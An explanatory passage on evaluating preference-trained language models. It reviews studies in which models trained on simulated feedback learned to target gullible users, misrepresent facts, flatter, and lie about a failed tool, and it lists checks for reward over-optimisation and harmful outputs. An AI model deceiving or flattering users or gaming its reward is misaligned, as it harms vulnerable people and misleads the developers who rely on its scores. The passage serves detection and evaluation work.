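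### How realistic the simulated users are

The simulated users in these studies were language models following instructions. Williams and colleagues generated their vulnerable users by asking for people who were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot. They concede that the advice setting, where harmful choices turned out well for the user, is unrealistic, but argue in defence that only a small minority of real users needs to behave this way. The policy also targeted vulnerable users when their descriptions did not mention gullibility.

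El and Zou's results depended on how they described the simulated audience. When they replaced life stories with demographic details such as age and income, misrepresentation and populism still rose, by 18% and 19% on average. Election disinformation did not change on average, and unsafe encouragement fell by 6%. They also note that real people can draw on outside knowledge and punish invented claims, which the simulated audience could not.

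In a test with real people, participants preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions to the original model's in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%, close to the simulated win rate of 55.9%. The simulation therefore predicted what people would find appealing, at least in sales, but the test doesn't show that they would have accepted false claims if they had known the facts. The GPT-4o update is stronger evidence that real feedback can encourage flattery, but there is no equally direct evidence that such feedback teaches a model to pick out vulnerable users.

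### Checks during and after training

A developer should first check whether responses have improved, then look for causes, and then for harm that doesn't show up in averages. These checks require held-out prompts and several checkpoints of the policy, including some from the first quarter of the first pass through the data.

1. Score each version with a second reward model that played no part in labelling or selecting pairs. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) treats the gap between the two models' scores as a measure of over-optimisation. Since reward models use different scales, the developer should subtract the starting policy's average from each model's scores and divide by their standard deviation. The warning sign is a rising score from the first model and a flat or falling one from the second. The second model should have different training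 data, and ideally a different starting model, or it may make the same mistakes. Wolf and colleagues found that averages can hide disagreement at high scores, so the top tenth of responses deserves a separate look.

2. Ask people to compare responses from the trained policy and the starting model, in random order and without knowing which is which. With 400 comparisons, a win rate of 52% could easily be chance. People can share the reward model's biases, so they need the relevant facts. In the booking example, they could spot the lie only if they saw that the tool had failed.

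3. Record the average log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses on held-out pairs. A widening gap with both values falling is the sign of likelihood displacement. Sampling new responses then shows whether the replacements are harmless variants or something worse. Safety prompts need their own average, because a fall in refusals can disappear in a large general dataset.

4. Compare the lengths of chosen and rejected responses before training, and track the length of the policy's responses afterwards. If the policy wins mainly when its response is longer, repeat the human comparison on pairs of similar length. The same comparison works for lists and headings.

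5. Estimate KL divergence from the policy's own responses, always measuring it against the original SFT model. Plotting the second reward model's score against this value shows where quality peaks. The peak can guide later runs with the same method and reward model but not with other methods. The best of 60,000 samples is at most about 10 nats from the starting policy, for example, while PPO in the experiments by Wolf and colleagues went past 200.

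6. Test the policy on users who are vulnerable or easy to please. The developer can write pairs of conversations that differ only in the user's background and check whether the advice changes. Others should make honesty unwelcome, for example when a tool has failed or the user's plan is bad. Random samples are a poor substitute. If 2% of users receive harmful responses, a sample of 50 conversations has a 36% chance of including none of them, and it takes about 150 to bring that below 5%. Because Williams and colleagues found that general tests missed the harm, these conversations should resemble the ones used in training. The developer should also decide before release which results would block it, so that good user ratings cannot override a failed test.
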